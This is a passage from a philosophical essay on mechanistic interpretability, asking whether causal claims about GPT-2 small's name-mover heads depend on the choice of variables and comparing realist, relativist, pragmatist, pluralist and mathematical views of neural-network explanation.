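A real case is the claim that the three main name movers in GPT-2 small cause it to prefer "Mary" to "John". Removing those heads barely reduces the preference unless we also hold the heads that take over for them at their original outputs. The name movers look like a minor cause if the causal model contains only them and the answer, and a major one if it also contains the heads that take over.

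### How well the premises hold up

The case for the first premise comes from Woodward's definition of a direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while we hold every other variable in a given set fixed. Without a set, "every other variable" has no meaning. The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that this makes causation depend on whoever picks the variables. Woodward replied that X is a cause outright if it correctly counts as one in at least one set, whether or not anyone has thought of that set. *Interventionism Defended* points out that adding variables to a model gives a more detailed account of a phenomenon without changing the phenomenon.

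Under Woodward's revised rule, the name movers are a cause of the preference because they count as one relative to a variable set that includes their replacements. But someone who knows only this might remove the name movers and be surprised at how little changes. To act on the claim, they also need to know which other heads to hold fixed. Using the claim therefore still requires specifying a variable set, even though the definition of a cause no longer refers to a particular one.

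The second premise is compatible with the fact that a network's program computes particular numbers in a particular order. The program narrows the choice of variables but doesn't settle it, because programmers can write the same network in several ways. They can compute y = h₁ + h₂ − 5 in one step, or first store the sum h₁ + h₂ as a separate number. In the relay network, adding one intermediate step like this was enough to reverse a verdict.

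In *The problem of variable choice*, Woodward accepts that different variables can lead to different causal conclusions, but assumes that some choices are better than others and defends several criteria for choosing. One plausible criterion is that setting a variable should have a definite effect, which rules out the merged aspirin dose. Criteria like this can eliminate bad sets of variables and still leave several good ones, as with the two descriptions of the relay network.

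The third premise is true of some outputs but not all. Suppose ablating a component changes the answer while the rest of the network responds as usual. Under Halpern's modified definition, that component is a cause in every accurate model that includes the component, its ablated value and the answer, whatever other variables are added. Verdicts conflict only for components that fail this test, usually because something else compensates when they are ablated. The conclusion that no verdict is independent of our choice is therefore too strong.

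Even in those cases, one can also deny that the verdicts conflict. How much the preference falls if the other heads can respond is a different question from how much it falls if they can't, and each has an answer. A defender of the argument can reply that researchers treat claims like "the name movers caused the preference" as simply true or false, even though such claims don't specify either question.

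Even if every step were sound, the argument would show only that the verdict depends on those choices, not that it is indeterminate, because it gives no reason to doubt the verdict once we have made them.

### Realism

Many interpretability researchers work as if there were one correct explanation to find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field is guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that humans can understand and careful work can uncover. It also says that researchers have no shared formal definition of such a description.

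Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network that generalises to new data contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, its "ur-explanation", which offers a way to define the target for researchers' explanations. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the network's own over some range of inputs. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs, since two programs can reach the same answers by different steps.

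They support this with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories were far from true. For example, satellite navigation works because it uses predictions from relativity, which is a reason to think that relativity is roughly right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice:

- Networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their representations did not correspond to real structure in the world.
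- If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

They conclude that ur-explanations exist and are unique. The argument somewhat supports their existence but gives much less support to their uniqueness, because two different explanations can both predict well. Searches of tiny networks found thousands of rival explanations, though a realist can fairly reply that most of those searches did not require a match at every layer. On the argument's first step, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hold in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that establishing what a model's mechanisms reveal about the world requires evidence from outside interpretability.

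If we cared only about faithfulness as defined, we would also have to prefer a complete record of the network's computation to the three-gate circuit for the equality task. The record matches the network's activations perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise it as a trivial explanation that is neither concise nor illuminating. The circuit matches less well because it leaves out which hidden unit in a pair is active.

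We therefore have to decide how much precision to give up for brevity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this. They endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that we also have to choose how to measure precision. Their realism is thus fairly modest. They hold that how faithful an explanation is has a definite answer once we fix the inputs and the measure, but that there is no definite answer to which explanation is best, because that depends on what the person using it already understands and wants to do.

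Another kind of realist holds that some variables are more natural than others. Some researchers think different networks' representations become more alike as the networks get larger and predict better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest this could be because the networks are converging on the true structure of the data. If networks with different designs did arrive at the same variables, that would be good evidence that the variables don't just reflect an analyst's choices. But researchers would need to use several methods to look for the variables, because a method that can only find linear features will find linear features in every network.

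Realism also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the explanation. A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", which humans could never grasp. They conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in such systems, but they offer no argument for this.

### Relativism

A relativist accepts that causal verdicts depend on the choice of variables but denies that this makes them subjective. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres per hour on a train travelling at 100. The passenger's speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both speeds are matters of fact, and it would be a mistake to ask which is the real one.

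This position suits neural networks particularly well, because anyone with the weights can in principle work out whether a causal explanation holds for a given set of variables. Two researchers who disagree about the name movers can each state their variables, and may find they expect the same result from every experiment.

Joshi and colleagues defend the related view that what researchers can identify about a system depends on how they can interact with it. In their example, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the data, a method trained on that data can't separate them. These examples don't show that the facts themselves depend on our tools, since one filing is magnetised whether or not anyone has a magnet.

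The main weakness of relativism is that it permits too much. Once we choose the lookup-table variable V to describe the tilted network, claims about what V causes are objectively true or false. A relativist can accept the true claims, but needs a further principle to explain why V is a worse variable than x₁.

### Pragmatism

For a pragmatist, that principle is usefulness. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network can implement an algorithm that doesn't explain its behaviour. They hold that a good explanation must also suit the goals, limitations and background knowledge of the people who want it.

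They apply this to M*, the equality circuit that becomes the three-gate circuit only under translation. If a child solved the task the way M* does, we might not want to explain the child's success by saying the child represents whether the second pair matches.

Geiger and colleagues think usefulness also depends on how the network works. An algorithm is unlikely to help us predict a network's behaviour on new inputs unless the network itself assigns those inputs to the algorithm's variables. They cite suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise when algorithms replace memorised answers in their hidden layers. Their pragmatism is therefore close to the view that some variables are more natural than others, although they expect the right restrictions on translations to vary between kinds of systems and tasks.

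*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view of explanations, as simplified models that help us predict, manipulate and control a system. When explanations tie because the class of permitted explanations is too broad, it recommends narrowing the class. When they tie because the behaviour is overdetermined, it recommends asking more questions, usually through more targeted interventions, such as removing the name movers while holding their replacements fixed.

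Joshi and colleagues warn that an explanation can be useful in one setting and fail in another. For example, ablating a circuit may suppress a behaviour on a test set, but the circuit may be unreliable on other inputs. They argue that researchers need causal assumptions to know when a practical success will carry over to other settings. I think a pragmatist should accept this, because our aims can determine which questions we ask about a network but not what happens when we intervene on it.

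### Pluralism

Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They draw on philosophical work in which one mechanism can be nested inside another. For example, a neuron's firing may be a single step in one mechanism, and the opening and closing of ion channels may explain how that step happens. Which level matters most depends on the researcher's aims. A researcher who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different decomposition from one who wants to detect deception.

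The comparison with nested mechanisms suits descriptions at different levels, which can all be true together, but not rival explanations at the same level that predict different results. If one explanation implies that ablating an attention head will change an answer and another implies that it won't, at least one is wrong, and researchers should run the experiment rather than accept both.

This distinction matters for the features that sparse autoencoders find. Suppose one setting produces a single feature for numbers, and another produces separate features for dates and prices. Both decompositions can be useful if dates and prices affect some outputs in the same way and others differently, but they can't both be right if they imply different results for the same change to the activations. Williams and colleagues likewise want to separate real empirical obstacles from problems that researchers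 create by expecting a single answer.

### Machine learning models as mathematics

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, challenges the assumption, shared by all these positions, that explanations of trained models are causal. In Buijsman's view, a trained model is a mathematical object, and software is an abstract specification distinct from any computer running it. A bug or a hardware fault can make a computer give the wrong output without changing the function the model was meant to compute. On this view, strictly speaking, nothing inside the model causes anything, and the output depends on the input roughly as a sum depends on the numbers added.

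Buijsman keeps most of interventionism and replaces "causes" with "depends on". But mathematical dependence has no obvious direction. The toy network's equation h₁ = 2x is equivalent to x = h₁ / 2, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone that x explains h₁ and not the reverse.

Some philosophers reply that dependence runs in only one direction because a change in the output doesn't determine a unique change in the input. Buijsman doesn't think this works, because programs exist that calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. Instead, Buijsman bases the direction of dependence on the order in which a computer runs the steps. Changing the input can change later values, but overwriting the output does not change the input.

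Here Buijsman seems to concede most of what a defender of causal explanation needs. A running network is a physical process, and Buijsman agrees that its steps are causally linked. When researchers ablate an attention head, they change the electrical states of a chip, and different states follow. If the explanation gets its direction from this process, it is natural to think the explanation is about the process.

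Buijsman's view is more convincing for questions that no ablation could answer. For instance, it is a theorem that no classifier can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases. This explains why a classifier that is perfectly fair by one definition is unfair by another, without depending on any process inside a particular machine.

Replacing "causes" with "depends on" doesn't avoid the original argument, though. How much the preference for "Mary" depends on the name movers still varies with whether we hold their replacements fixed.

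### The same dispute about memory in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they look for engrams, the physical traces of memories. An engram might consist of molecules, synapses between neurons, or groups of neurons. Philosophers call the physical thing that carries a representation its vehicle. Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* describes two ways the vehicle can be unclear.

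Researchers may not know where a vehicle begins and ends. If they add a few neurons to the group they have identified, the new group may be a better estimate of the same engram or a different engram. In practice, the boundary often depends on the precision of their instruments.

The other is that researchers may not know which candidate is the real vehicle. Interventions on the brain usually change several things at once, and researchers can't hold the rest constant while they change one part. A coarser description, such as the percentage of neurons active in a region, makes the pattern easier to find again in another brain, but it leaves molecules and synapses as possible vehicles.

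Mace treats both problems as gaps in our knowledge. Scientists usually close such gaps by checking a result with several methods, but this requires knowing what would count as finding the same vehicle again. Mace therefore recommends pragmatism about vehicles. When a commenter asked what the word "representation" adds to a causal account, Mace agreed that the causal organisation provides much of the explanation, and suggested that talk of representation connects that organisation to things outside the brain.

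Hu and colleagues find that researchers in neuroscience and interpretability face recurring obstacles of this kind when they infer mechanisms. But in neural networks, researchers can see which of Mace's problems come from limited access, because they can change one head, neuron or direction while holding other parts fixed, and so compare candidates much more directly. They still have to decide how large an effect a component must have to belong to a circuit, and different cutoffs give different circuits. Full access therefore helps a great deal in choosing between candidates but isn't enough to determine where a vehicle ends, and the same problem might remain in neuroscience even with better instruments.

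### What each position makes of the name movers

The claim that the name movers cause GPT-2 small to prefer "Mary" is a useful test case because supporters of every position can accept the same experimental results.

| Position | Do the name movers cause the preference? | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes, if the network's own algorithm uses them to produce the name | Rival explanations that give the job to other heads and match every layer equally well, including on new inputs |
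| Relativism | Only slightly if their replacements can respond, but strongly if we hold the replacements fixed | A reason to prefer one set of variables that doesn't depend on anyone's aims |
| Pragmatism | Yes, for explaining how the model normally finds the name, but removing them alone is a poor way to stop it | An explanation that serves every purpose well but is false |
| Pluralism | Yes, at the level of heads, though descriptions in terms of neurons or layers may be equally good | Methods with different aims that keep finding the same decomposition |
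| Models as mathematics | The preference depends on them, but only a running copy of the model contains causes | A feature of these explanations that only causation can account for |

The evidence so far doesn't refute realism. Researchers have found very different circuits in GPT-2 that choose the right name, but they judged those circuits by their answers, not by whether the circuits predicted the activations at each layer.

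A possible objection to pragmatism is that the dormant pathway in the earlier three-unit network gives perfect control of the output by a route the network doesn't normally use. A pragmatist can reply that an explanation based on this pathway doesn't serve every purpose, because it fails as soon as we block the pathway. A false explanation would count against pragmatism only if it passed that test and every other one we might care about, but it would then be hard to say what made it false.
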